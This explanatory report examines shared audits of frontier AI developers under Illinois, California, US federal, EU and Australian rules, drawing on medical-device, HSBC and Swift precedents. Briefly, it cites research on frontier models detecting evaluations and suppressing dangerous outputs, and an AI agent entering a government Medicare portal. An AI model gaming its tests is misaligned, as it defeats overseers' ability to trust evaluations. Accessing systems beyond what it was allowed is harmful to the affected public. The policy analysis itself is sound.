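# Shared audits of frontier AI developers: one independent auditor reporting to several jurisdictions

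## What a shared audit is and which audits the law now requires

In a shared audit, one independent auditor examines a company once, and regulators in several jurisdictions use the findings. The companies discussed here are frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Each law sets its own threshold for which companies count as frontier developers. The auditor checks whether a developer keeps its safety commitments, meaning the checkable promises and legal duties that govern how it tests, secures, deploys and reports on its models.

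As of 4 December 2026, no AI audit scheme has one auditor reporting to several governments. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. California has set rules on who may call themselves an AI auditor but does not require any developer to hire one. Six large companies have promised the White House that they will each have an external auditor by the end of December. Legislators in Washington and Canberra are working on further measures.

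### Audit, evaluation, inspection

People use the words "evaluation", "audit" and "inspection" loosely, and so do some of the laws below. An evaluation tests a model, for example to see whether it can help someone build a weapon or tries to evade its monitoring. An audit checks a company against a list of requirements. The auditor gathers evidence (documents, logs, interviews, perhaps fresh tests of the model) and states whether the company met each requirement. A developer whose model passes every evaluation could still fail an audit, for example because it promised to run the tests before release but ran them a month after. Public officials carry out an inspection under their own legal powers, so they can demand evidence that a private auditor has to request.

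The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives the most detailed statutory description of an audit. In a report signed by the lead auditor, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Act's main duties, explain any material deviation, assess the developer's internal controls, and describe the method used and the information reviewed.

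The nearest example of an inspector is the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Office can run its own evaluations and appoint independent experts, and that the European Commission can require source code, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and access to internal systems. Mills is a trade journalist summarising a long regulation, so a lawyer would want to check that list against the regulation before relying on it.

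An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. The term refers only to this access, so an embedded evaluator might carry out a full audit or only test models.

### What sets a shared audit apart

The member regulators are the public authorities that have agreed to receive and use the shared auditor's findings. Before any work starts, they agree on the common criteria, a list of requirements that the auditor checks every developer against. Requirements specific to one jurisdiction go into a national annex. One member, the lead regulator, deals with the auditor day to day on behalf of the others. The auditor makes an adverse finding if it concludes that the developer broke a commitment, or if it cannot verify that the developer kept one. Each member then decides under its own law how to respond.

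Mutual recognition can also leave a developer with a single audit, but it differs from a shared audit. Each jurisdiction keeps its own rules and auditors, and agrees to accept audits made under the other's. An Australian regulator that recognised an Illinois audit would have had no say in what the auditor examined, and no claim on the auditor's time afterwards. Illinois has a one-sided version in its own statute. The state's emergency management agency is to designate federal rules with audit requirements at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer that follows a designated rule counts as complying with the Illinois Act. An audit under European or Australian law cannot qualify, however strict it is, because the agency can designate only federal rules.

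In a joint inspection, several regulators send their own officials to inspect the developer together, and each uses its own powers and reaches its own conclusion. Some governments will prefer this because they can deal with the developer directly instead of through a private firm. But every participating regulator then needs staff who can understand a frontier developer's training records, and few regulators have such staff.

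An international inspectorate would be a standing body with its own right of entry, probably under a treaty. The usual comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. States would have to give up a good deal to create one for AI. A shared auditor requires much less of them because it has no powers of its own. Its access depends on a contract and on whatever duty national law puts on the developer to let an auditor in, and it cannot punish anybody.

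### The laws, the bills and the pledge

Illinois is the only American state that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. The requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each must commission an audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The audit covers, among other things, the company's frontier AI framework, the public document explaining how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 7 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

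The auditor gives its report to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer may redact this copy on permitted grounds, such as trade secrets and national security. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, which suggests that the drafters expected the state to receive a few, but no clause requires a developer to hand one over.

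On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one. A law-firm summary on Mondaq describes two tiers. Under AB 1405, anyone who wants to audit an AI company's controls for compliance with state law must be on a state register from 1 January 2029. Under SB 813, an auditor can also apply to become an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers. Developers have a mild incentive to be audited, because in a lawsuit over harm from a model, the fact of an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome.

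An executive order of 18 September brought some of the deadlines forward. The state must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. The Mondaq summary gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 for the opening of the register, without reconciling them. The order also gave officials until 16 November 2026 to advise the governor on placing IVOs on site at frontier developers.

California's earlier frontier law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, but neither requires an audit, according to the law firm Cooley. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois Act closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two laws. An auditor who has checked a developer's framework for Illinois has therefore already done much of the work that an audit for California or New York would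 involve, if either state required one. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes a Virginia state study of how to license AI auditors that could lead to a bill in early 2027.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would replace much of this. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes two upper tiers. A developer with gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, measured over three years, would need an independent compliance audit every year. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an IVO for continuous assessment. The redacted audit report would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, the US Attorney General and every state attorney general who opts in. The bill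 would bar states from imposing their own audit rules on frontier developers, and the summary names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists six sponsors from both parties and shows no action since 23 July 2026, when the House referred the bill to committee.

The EU has no annual outside audit for frontier models. Since 2 August 2025, according to Mills, a provider whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk must evaluate it with standardised protocols, attack it to find weaknesses and document the results. The Code of Practice is a voluntary companion that providers can sign to show how they meet the Act, and its safety and security chapter asks signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators, with exceptions. (The EU does compel independent audits of very large online platforms, under its Digital Services Act, so the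 omission is not for want of a precedent.)

Australia has announced AI standards but has no draft bill. The government first promised the standards in July 2026, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, and Capital Brief (2026) reported a plan to bring legislation to parliament in early 2027. The plan became firmer because an OpenAI agent got into a government Medicare data portal in June, and Australian authorities did not hear of it until September.

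On 10 November ministers announced mandatory protections for "all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia" (quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*). Those companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, and a new regulator would enforce the duty. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement has no thresholds and no start date. It is also unclear whether "independent evaluation" will amount to an audit in the sense above. A parliamentary committee has since recommended both evaluation and auditing, but its recommendations are not binding (Piper Alderman, *Australia’s AI Inquiry*, 2026).

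On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, a one-page document on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Each company agrees to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board read both sets of reports. According to the National Law Review analysis, the accord does not set auditor qualifications, independence standards or test methods, require anything to be published, or name an agency to supervise.

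The companies had no deadline for hiring an external auditor until 3 December, when they agreed with the administration to hire one by 31 December 2026 (CNA, 2026). CNA lists SpaceX in place of xAI. The board committees "will aim" to meet by 31 January 2027. Four weeks is a short time to find an auditor for a kind of audit that has no agreed method, and some of the first audits will presumably be superficial.

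| Instrument | Who it covers | Outside audit compulsory? | Who receives the result | From | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500 million | Yes, every year | The public, the state agency and the attorney general, all in redacted form | 1 January 2028 | Law | Illinois General Assembly |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | No | The company that ordered the audit; the summary mentions no duty to send it to the state | IVO criteria due 1 May 2027; register compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Law | Mondaq |
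| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, on thresholds close to Illinois's | No | No audit, so no result | No audit date | Law | Cooley |
| US FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending; a higher tier above $5 billion and $10 billion | Yes, every year; the higher tier also needs an IVO | The public (redacted), Under Secretary of Commerce, US Attorney General, state attorneys general who opt in | No date; three sets of rules on 180-day clocks | Bill | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
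| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | No annual audit; the AI Office can evaluate or appoint experts | The AI Office | 2 August 2025 | Law; the Code is voluntary | Mills |
| Australian AI standards | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia, threshold open | Companies would have to allow independent evaluation | Open | No date; bill planned for early 2027 | Announcement | Piper Alderman |
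| White House accord | The six signatories | Pledged | A committee of the company's own board | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Pledge | CNA |

### One developer under four authorities

Larkfield is an invented developer headquartered in California. It sells one model in Illinois, the EU and Australia. It trained that model with more than 10²⁶ operations, takes in $6 billion a year and has spent $11 billion on AI development over three years. The year is 2028. Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act (which would put Larkfield in the top tier), and Larkfield never signed the White House accord. The example must also assume that Australia's parliament has passed a law that requires audits, along the lines its committee recommended.

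Suppose Larkfield commits in its framework to let nobody copy the weights of an unreleased model without approval from two senior employees. Illinois law requires a framework to cover the security of unreleased weights and the developer to comply with it, so the annual auditor will want the access logs. SB 53 requires Larkfield to have a framework in California too, though an audit there is optional. The AI Office could ask for the same logs under its right to see internal systems. Australia's regulator, charged with checking "security controls across all stages of development and deployment", would presumably send an evaluator to read them as well. Three teams could therefore review the same logs, or four if Larkfield buys a Californian audit to help it in court.

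In a shared audit, one team would read the logs, and the common criteria would include the test of the two-person rule because every member wants it. Tests that only some members want would go in an annex. Illinois, for instance, wants a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's *internal* use of its models, and the auditor would check for Illinois alone that Larkfield had sent these summaries.

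Larkfield could partly arrange this for itself under current law. Nothing in the Illinois Act appears to stop its auditor from using the same evidence for another client or government, so long as the Illinois report has the required contents. SB 813 goes further by requiring California to let auditors reuse reports prepared for substantially similar requirements, after an analysis of the gaps. The Australian committee suggested that developers who train their models offshore could meet Australia's requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes.

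That suggestion is probably the closest any official body has come to proposing a shared scheme, and it is one idea in a report with 46 recommendations. The FRONTIER Act would send one report to many attorneys general, which is a form of sharing, but only within one country and under one federal rule. The accord, by contrast, sets up no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so six companies can each hire a different auditor to examine different things.

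### Whether sharing is a good idea

Nobody has tried a shared audit with AI, so the arguments for and against it rest mainly on reasoning, with some evidence from how the separate regimes are working out so far.

The best reason to share audits is the shortage of qualified people. Illinois calls for auditors who employ or contract with experts in the safety of frontier models, and most such experts presumably work for the developers. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that when Australia announced its AI Safety Institute would do the independent assessments, the head of the Australian Computer Society asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" If four jurisdictions each required a separate annual audit of the six companies in the accord, there would be 24 audits a year. Sharing would reduce that to six, each somewhat longer because of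 the annexes.

Confidentiality is a weaker argument for shared audits than it first appears, because sharing an auditor reduces one security risk but probably creates another. Each audit team adds a group of outsiders who know how a developer guards its weights, so one team is safer than four. Illinois lawmakers were worried enough about this exposure to let developers forbid note-taking and insist on review at their own premises. But an auditor who works for several governments will probably end up working for several developers too, and a thief could then get the confidential material of most of the industry by breaking into a single firm.

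The benefit of comparability is harder to dispute. An Illinois auditor will report on whether a developer substantially complied with the Act, while an auditor under the accord will report to a board committee on whether controls work as intended. A regulator comparing the two reports could not tell which developer was safer. Common criteria would at least have auditors answer the same questions about every developer.

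One objection to sharing an auditor is that its mistakes mislead every member regulator at once. Suppose that any one audit has a 20% chance of missing a particular breach. If three audits fail independently, all of them miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). A single shared audit misses it 20% of the time, which on its face is a decisive argument against sharing.

The three audits would not be independent, because the auditors would read the same documents from the same company and probably run similar tests. Mills describes research by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic in which frontier models detect that they are under evaluation and suppress dangerous outputs. Such a model could fool three teams about as easily as one. Three teams competing for the same few experts may also each do worse work. At a 40% miss rate, even fully independent audits would all fail 6.4% of the time.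 If the Illinois auditor catches the breach, that helps the Australian regulator only if the finding reaches Australia, which separate audits do nothing to ensure. The true gap between separate and shared audits is therefore much smaller than the arithmetic suggests, but there surely is one. A shared scheme needs some form of back-check, in which someone else repeats part of the audit to test the first auditor's work.

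Regulators who must agree on common criteria may settle on the least demanding version. The American texts differ widely. In Illinois, the auditor mainly checks whether a developer follows the state's Act and its own framework. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have to judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is far harder and would divide experts. If both regulators had to share criteria, they would probably drift towards checking whether developers did what they wrote down, since both could accept that. National annexes let a stricter member ask for more, but each one brings back some of the duplication that sharing was supposed to remove.

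The objection that will carry most weight with governments, I suspect rightly, is loss of national control.

Australia waited about three months to hear that a foreign company's agent had been inside one of its systems, and it will not readily leave the next check to an auditor in California who deals mainly with another country's regulator. Europeans and Australians also have reason to be wary of an American government evaluator. Mills cites an AP report that staff at CAISSI, the US federal body that offers voluntary pre-release reviews of models, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That episode is a reason to use an auditor that no single government controls rather than rely on any one country's agency.

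A member of a shared scheme would keep its legal powers. The AI Office, for example, could still demand Larkfield's logs the day after the shared auditor had approved them. But a member's staff would find it harder to stay in practice, and a regulator whose staff have not examined a developer themselves in five years will struggle to tell a good audit from a bad one.

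## Audits that already serve several regulators

Regulators in two other industries have already shared an outside examiner. Medical device regulators began a three-year pilot of shared audits in 2014 and have used them routinely since 2017, and five countries now take part. In banking, one monitor checked HSBC for both American and British authorities after the bank settled a criminal case in the United States in 2012. Every authority kept its own powers in both cases, which bears directly on the fear that sharing an auditor means losing national control. Neither case involved AI, and they are useful only as far as their circumstances match those of AI audits.

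### How the device audit works

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) lets a manufacturer satisfy the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States with one audit. The US member is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) sets out the rules as of that August.

Private certification firms, which the scheme calls auditing organisations, carry out the audits. The regulators recognise these firms jointly, so recognition counts in all five countries. To get it, a firm has to show that it knows each country's rules. The regulators' assessors visit the firm's head office and accompany its auditors to a factory, where they watch without helping or prompting. They return every year of a four-year cycle. The five regulators sit on a governing council as equal partners, with no lead regulator.

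The manufacturer picks a recognised firm, negotiates the price and pays, but it cannot object to the individual auditors the firm sends. The firm starts with a complete audit, reviewing the manufacturer's documents and then checking that the manufacturer does what they describe. Partial audits follow in each of the next two years, and a complete audit in the third year restarts the cycle. The firm or a regulator can add a special or unannounced audit at any time.

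The auditors examine the manufacturer's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing and making devices and handling faults. They check it against ISO 13485, the international standard for such systems, and against the rules of each country where the manufacturer sells. The regulators have divided the audit into a fixed sequence of tasks, each listing the clauses of the standard and the national rules it covers. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, one task is to verify that management has provided for enough staff and resources. The guidance suggests that auditors ask for several recent requests for resources and find out what happened to them.

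A manufacturer that needs all 90 audit tasks, at 12 to 35 minutes each, requires about 18 to 53 hours of auditing. Country-specific requirements increase the work.

The auditor grades each failure from 1 to 5, with 5 the most serious. The auditing organisation must notify the regulators within five working days if it finds any grade 5 failure, more than two grade 4 failures, fraud, a counterfeit product or a threat to public health. The manufacturer has 15 days from the date of the auditor's failure report to produce a plan for fixing each problem. For grade 4 and 5 failures, it must also prove within 30 days of the end of the audit that it has carried out the fix. The regulators must receive the full audit package within 45 days of the end of the audit.

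Suppose Larkfield's auditor worked to the same timetable and found that one employee had copied the weights of an unreleased model without the two approvals. If the auditor graded that a 5, all four authorities would know within a working week.

The five regulators receive the reports through a secure online platform. They do not publish the reports or a list of the manufacturers that take part. An outside regulator can ask the manufacturer for a report, or ask a member with which it has a confidentiality agreement. A 2021 copy of the FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* page lists Argentina, South Korea and Singapore as affiliates, which get reports from the manufacturer. The EU and the UK are observers, which can attend meetings but do not use the audits in place of their own.

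### What each regulator does with the report

The auditing organisation alone decides whether to certify a manufacturer, but no regulator has to agree with its decision. A bad report does not automatically bar a company from all five markets, because a failure may concern only one country's rules. The FDA guidance describes five quite different uses of the same audit.

| Country | Status of the audit | What the regulator does with it | Limits |
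|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Compulsory | Requires an MDSAP certificate for a licence to sell any device above the lowest risk class | Acts on the certificate, not the report |
| United States | Replaces an inspection | Accepts the report in place of a routine inspection | Still inspects when it suspects a problem, to follow up earlier failures, and before approving the highest-risk devices |
| Japan | Replaces an inspection or paperwork | Exempts a site from an on-site inspection, or accepts the report in place of many of the documents | Excludes some sites, such as those that use human or animal tissue, and may inspect anyway |
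| Brazil | Can replace an inspection | May grant or renew a manufacturing certificate for higher-risk devices without a visit of its own | Disregards the audit if it refused certification after its own last inspection, until the company passes a new one |
| Australia | Evidence | Weighs the report and certificate along with other evidence when it decides whether a device may go on sale | Requires the audit to have covered Australian rules |

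The FDA takes only advisory action, such as sending a warning letter, on the basis of a shared MDSAP report. This is because auditors must refer to the evidence behind each finding but do not have to collect it as an FDA inspector would. The FDA has to send its own inspectors before it can go to court.

A regulator that distrusts an audit can refuse to rely on the report, ask for a special audit of a particular issue, or carry out its own inspection, but it cannot order the firm to redo the audit.

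### The pilot and the complaints

The regulators set numerical targets, then tested the scheme from January 2014 to December 2016. The FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Final Pilot Report* (2017) records which targets they met.

The regulators wanted about 330 manufacturing sites to join the MDSAP pilot, a tenth of the roughly 3,300 manufacturers with Canadian licences. MD+DI's *Industry Participation is a Limiting Factor for MDSAP Pilot* reported that only 45 had signed up by July 2015, and the final count was 161. The number then doubled in the first six months of 2017, by which time Canada had announced that it would replace its own audit scheme with MDSAP. Since 2019, Canada has accepted only MDSAP audits. Canada's decision to make the scheme mandatory probably did more to increase participation than the scheme's advantages did.

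The consistency figures are the most relevant to a shared AI audit, and they are mixed. Of 108 reports that the regulators sampled, 88% followed the required format. In a harder test, four of the regulators checked whether they could each base a decision on the same report. Canada did not take part because it relies on certificates. All four could use 36 of the 61 reports in the sample, or 59%, against a target of more than 80%. Three of the four met the target individually, so much of the shortfall came from one regulator, which the FDA does not name. Many of the rejected reports became usable once the auditing organisation supplied more information.

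The regulators had also planned to check whether they drew the same conclusions from the same report. They dropped this test before the pilot ended because, they said, each regulator reads a report against different rules. That is a fair point about national requirements, but they had designed the test for the common requirements, where they were all supposed to apply the same standard. The pilot therefore left open the most interesting question about the scheme, which is whether regulators applying the same standard to the same evidence would agree.

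Regulators watched 16 audits and none overran its allotted hours, though one manufacturer ended its audit early. This shows that the timetable was realistic, but not that manufacturers spent less time on audits overall. According to the Johner Institute, Health Canada forecast savings of 10% for firms with up to 45 employees and 20% for those with up to 15.

The pilot report has no figures on cost. A reader commenting on a Quality Digest article claimed that the audits cost at least 25% more than the existing ones, but gave no source, so the number deserves little weight. The same reader made a better argument about incentives. FDA inspections are free, and they are rare for factories abroad. A manufacturer that joined the scheme would pay for an annual audit to avoid an inspection that might never come, and would give the results to five regulators, any of which could act on them.

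The Johner Institute gives similar reasons for the slow start. The list of requirements tends to grow as countries add theirs, and the scheme leaves out Europe, one of the most important markets. The institute also considers the audit a higher hurdle than an ordinary ISO 13485 audit, especially for small companies with less critical devices. One reason may be that the scheme stopped basing audit time on the number of employees. RAPS's *MDSAP to Continue Past Pilot Phase in 2016* attributes that change to the FDA's view that headcount is a poor indicator of risk.

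None of the pilot's targets covered whether the auditors caught existing failures, even though Europe's breast implant scandal had recently raised doubts about whether private device auditors did.

### How far the device scheme is a model for AI

The device scheme's division of labour would carry over easily. A shared AI audit would have common criteria and national annexes, much as the device scheme has common tasks with national requirements attached, and the device scheme shows that five regulators can each act differently on the same report. An AI scheme could copy the grades and the five-day notice almost unchanged, but it should probably not copy the rule on evidence. If Larkfield's auditor only describes the access logs and does not preserve them, the logs may no longer exist when a regulator wants to take Larkfield to court two months later.

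The main thing frontier AI lacks is a safety standard as mature as ISO 13485. That standard existed long before the pilot, and the members' own rules already overlapped heavily with it, so the regulators mostly had to map their requirements onto it. Larkfield's regulators would have to write a common standard first, and the FDA's experience suggests that even then some of them might not find the resulting reports usable.

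The device regulators also kept the hardest judgement, whether the highest-risk devices are safe and effective, out of the scheme. An MDSAP audit covers how a company works. The FDA judges the safety and effectiveness of the highest-risk devices itself, and it will not accept a shared audit in place of its own inspections when it does. It explains that countries assess such devices differently and disagree on whether a regulator or a third party should make the final decision.

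The AI laws differ in the same way. The compliance check that Illinois requires resembles an MDSAP audit, while the FRONTIER Act's judgement of whether precautions are good enough is much closer to the part that the FDA kept for itself. Only a shared AI audit of the Illinois kind therefore has a working precedent.

Thirteen auditing organisations took part in the pilot, with thousands of potential clients. If one organisation loses its recognition, its clients hire another and resume the audit cycle where they left off. If a handful of frontier developers shared one auditor, losing that auditor would stop every audit at once.

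A voluntary AI scheme would also have more trouble recruiting companies than the pilot had. Device makers could hope to avoid some existing inspections by joining. Most jurisdictions do not yet audit frontier developers, so for now a developer would avoid few audits by joining.

### One monitor at HSBC for two countries

In December 2012, HSBC admitted to failures that had let drug traffickers launder about $881 million through its American bank, and to breaking US sanctions. It agreed to forfeit $1.256 billion. In return, the US Department of Justice gave it a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges but drop them at the end if the company keeps its promises. One of HSBC's promises was to hire an independent monitor.

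On the same day, Britain's Financial Services Authority took action that it described as separate from the American action but coordinated with it (FSA, 2012). It ordered HSBC to employ an independent monitor to check compliance with British rules on money laundering and sanctions, and to have the monitor report to a committee of the bank's board and to regulators. HSBC used one monitor to meet both the American and British requirements.

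American authorities controlled most of the appointment. Under the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, HSBC had 30 days to propose three candidates. The candidates needed expertise in both American and British law on money laundering, and enough independence from the bank to be impartial. The department could reject all three and suggest others. HSBC could not employ the monitor for at least a year after his term ended. The Federal Reserve also took part in the selection, according to the Department of Justice's *Leopold v. DOJ* (2022), a digest of a later court ruling.

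The monitor was to evaluate the internal controls of HSBC's parent company in London and of its subsidiaries. His access abroad was limited, because HSBC promised its subsidiaries' compliance only as far as local law and the instructions of local regulators allowed. A shared AI auditor would face the same problem if a developer kept its logs in a country whose law restricted their export.

He reported periodically to the bank and the American government, with recommendations, and the agreement kept the reports confidential. Some of his findings are public because prosecutors summarised them for a court in April 2015. The Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2017), repeats the summary. The monitor believed that HSBC was acting in good faith and making real progress. He also found that progress was too slow in places, that the bank still had much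 work to do before it followed its own written policies, and that senior managers in one business line had not cooperated properly with internal compliance reviews.

The case is most useful for AI because it was legally simple. Each government used its own powers to demand a monitor, and the American agreement described one who was qualified for both jobs, so the governments didn't need a treaty or a new institution. Illinois and Australia could similarly write their requirements so that one firm could meet both, and Larkfield could then hire that firm.

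Larkfield's regulators would lack the established relationship that HSBC's regulators had. The FSA already acted as lead regulator for the whole HSBC group, and the Federal Reserve (2012) announced that the FSA had agreed to help supervise the Fed's order against the bank. Larkfield has no equivalent lead regulator, and its home state does not require an audit.

The other was the threat of prosecution. The department could prosecute if it decided, "in its sole discretion", that HSBC had broken the agreement, and could then use the bank's admissions as evidence. It could also extend the agreement by up to a year. Larkfield has admitted nothing and faces no charges, so an auditor who meets resistance there has far less leverage. Some of HSBC's senior managers obstructed internal reviews even while the charges were pending. Auditors doing an ordinary annual audit of a developer should expect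 at least as much resistance.

### The fight over the monitor's report

In January 2015, the monitor completed a report of about a thousand pages, which journalists and members of the public have been trying to get released for most of the time since. The district judge in the criminal case had decided that he had the power to supervise the settlement, and in April 2015 he ordered the government to file the report with the court. Prosecutors asked him to seal it, arguing that publication would make the monitor less effective and show criminals the weaknesses in HSBC's controls.

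That November, Hubert Dean Moore, who had complained about HSBC to a consumer regulator, wrote to the judge and suggested that the report might be relevant to his complaint. The judge treated the letter as a request to unseal the report and granted it in January 2016, with redactions and with five of the six appendices still sealed. HSBC and the government appealed and won in July 2017. The Second Circuit held that the judge had no authority to oversee the settlement without some sign of misconduct by prosecutors. The report was therefore not a court document, and the public had no right to see it on that ground. The judges noted that the proper route was a freedom of information request.

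BuzzFeed and Jason Leopold, then one of its reporters, sued for the report under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2022 a district court in Washington let the Justice Department withhold the entire report under an exemption for reports on bank examinations. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back in *Leopold v. DOJ* (2024) because the department had not adequately explained what harm releasing a redacted version would cause.

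The department then cited three kinds of harm from disclosure: to the prosecution of financial crime, to bank regulation, and to the security of the banks themselves (Department of Justice, *Leopold v. DOJ*, 2025). In March 2025 the district court declined to rule for either side (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Leopold v. DOJ*). On 15 January 2026 it ruled for the department because disclosure, even with redactions, could make foreign regulators less willing to cooperate (Berg, *BuzzFeed Loses Bid To Unseal HSBC Laundering Report*, 2026). The plaintiffs appealed, and three business groups, two of them from banking, filed a brief arguing for secrecy (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Leopold v. DOJ D.C. Circuit*).

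The road map argument applies at least as well to AI, since a thief could use a full report on Larkfield's security to work out where to look for the weights. But because the HSBC report was kept secret, outsiders still could not judge the quality of the monitor's work, or whether the authorities had responded sensibly to it, eleven years after he wrote it. Illinois, by contrast, requires developers to publish a redacted copy of each audit report, and a shared scheme that includes Illinois would have to respect that requirement.

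The Justice Department could also rely on an exemption for banks. A US federal agency holding a shared report on Larkfield would need some other ground for keeping it confidential, perhaps trade secrets. Until a court accepted such a ground, European and Australian regulators would have good reason to keep their most sensitive information out of any report an American agency would receive.

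## The agreement between the regulators

Regulators that want one auditor for several frontier developers, year after year, need a standing agreement about who belongs to the scheme, who deals with the auditor and what happens when they disagree. The authorities overseeing HSBC could manage without one, using parallel orders against a single bank. The agreement could take four legal forms, and the choice depends mostly on how soon the regulators want to start and whether they need to force a developer to open its records.

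### Four legal forms

A treaty is the most ambitious form of agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes one that would require audits of a developer's models, information security and governance once its training runs pass a set amount of computing. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a developer to pause. A treaty can create a strong right of access because it binds states, which must then bind developers through their own laws.

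It would also take years. The states would first have to agree on the computing threshold, and the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of ten thousand. Then they would have to keep the threshold up to date. One proposal has states meeting at least once a year to do this, while other researchers want a revision as often as every couple of months. Governments can't renegotiate a treaty that often, so they would have to leave the threshold to a committee.

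A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of how public authorities intend to work together. It normally creates no legal duties, so the heads of the agencies can often sign it without parliamentary approval. One memorandum can cover many authorities. For example, the EBA and ECB made the *Memorandum of Understanding on the cooperation framework for information sharing* (2025) with national central banks and supervisors. But a memorandum cannot oblige a developer to do anything, or override a secrecy law that stops an authority from sharing what it knows.

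A contract that also binds the developer can require it to give access, perhaps in return for fewer separate audits, and a court can enforce that requirement. But no developer has to sign, and one that has signed can let the contract run out or choose to pay damages rather than show its logs. HSBC's deal with American prosecutors worked much like a contract, but the bank was facing charges when it agreed.

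The last option is private certification, in which a private body writes a standard and certifies the developers that meet it. Each regulator then decides for itself whether to accept the certificate. This is the quickest option because the regulators don't have to agree, but they have no say in what the certifier checks. A certificate could also easily overstate how safe a system is. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet give confident assurance that a system is safe.

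| Form | Time to start | Whom it binds | Can it compel access? | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Years | States, which then bind developers by law | Yes, once national law provides for it | Formal notice on the treaty's terms |
| Memorandum of understanding | Months | Nobody in law | No, though each member keeps its own powers | A letter, usually with some notice |
| Contract with the developer | Months, if the developer is willing | Everyone who signs | Yes, through a court, while the contract lasts | A termination clause, which the developer may be able to use too |
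| Private certification | Weeks, once a certifier exists | The developer and the certifier | No; a developer that refuses gets no certificate | The regulator stops accepting certificates |

The times are rough judgements, since no group of regulators has used any of these forms for a shared AI audit. The forms combine well. Regulators could sign a memorandum with one another, offer developers a standard contract, and rely on national law if a developer refuses to sign it. The central banks that oversee Swift began with memoranda and obtained a law much later.

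### How central banks oversee Swift

Swift carries payment and securities messages between about 12,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and territories. It is not a bank, so banking rules do not apply to it directly, but a long failure would delay payments almost everywhere. The central banks of the G10, a group of large, mostly Western economies, have overseen it together since 1998.

The arrangement resembles a shared audit, except that central bank staff examine the company instead of a private auditor. It is therefore good evidence on how regulators can divide the oversight of one company, but none on how they would manage an outside auditor.

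The National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024) sets out the legal basis for overseeing Swift. The bank leads this oversight because Swift has its headquarters in Belgium. It signed one memorandum with Swift and a separate one with each of the other G10 central banks involved. Those central banks have no agreements of their own with Swift and deal with it through joint working groups.

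A dedicated Belgian team monitors Swift day to day, passes information to the other overseers and prepares their meetings. A Technical Group does the fieldwork. Senior officials in the Oversight Group decide what to examine, reach conclusions and make recommendations, which an Executive Group takes to Swift's board and management. Other G20 central banks can discuss the results in a wider forum, which Swift dates to 2012, fourteen years after the oversight began.

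The overseers measure Swift against five broad expectations, which cover risk management, information security, reliability, technology planning and communication with users. In 2023 the Oversight Group chose to look at how Swift manages risks from its suppliers. The overseers read Swift's policies, then spent a week interviewing staff from several departments, with help from other central banks.

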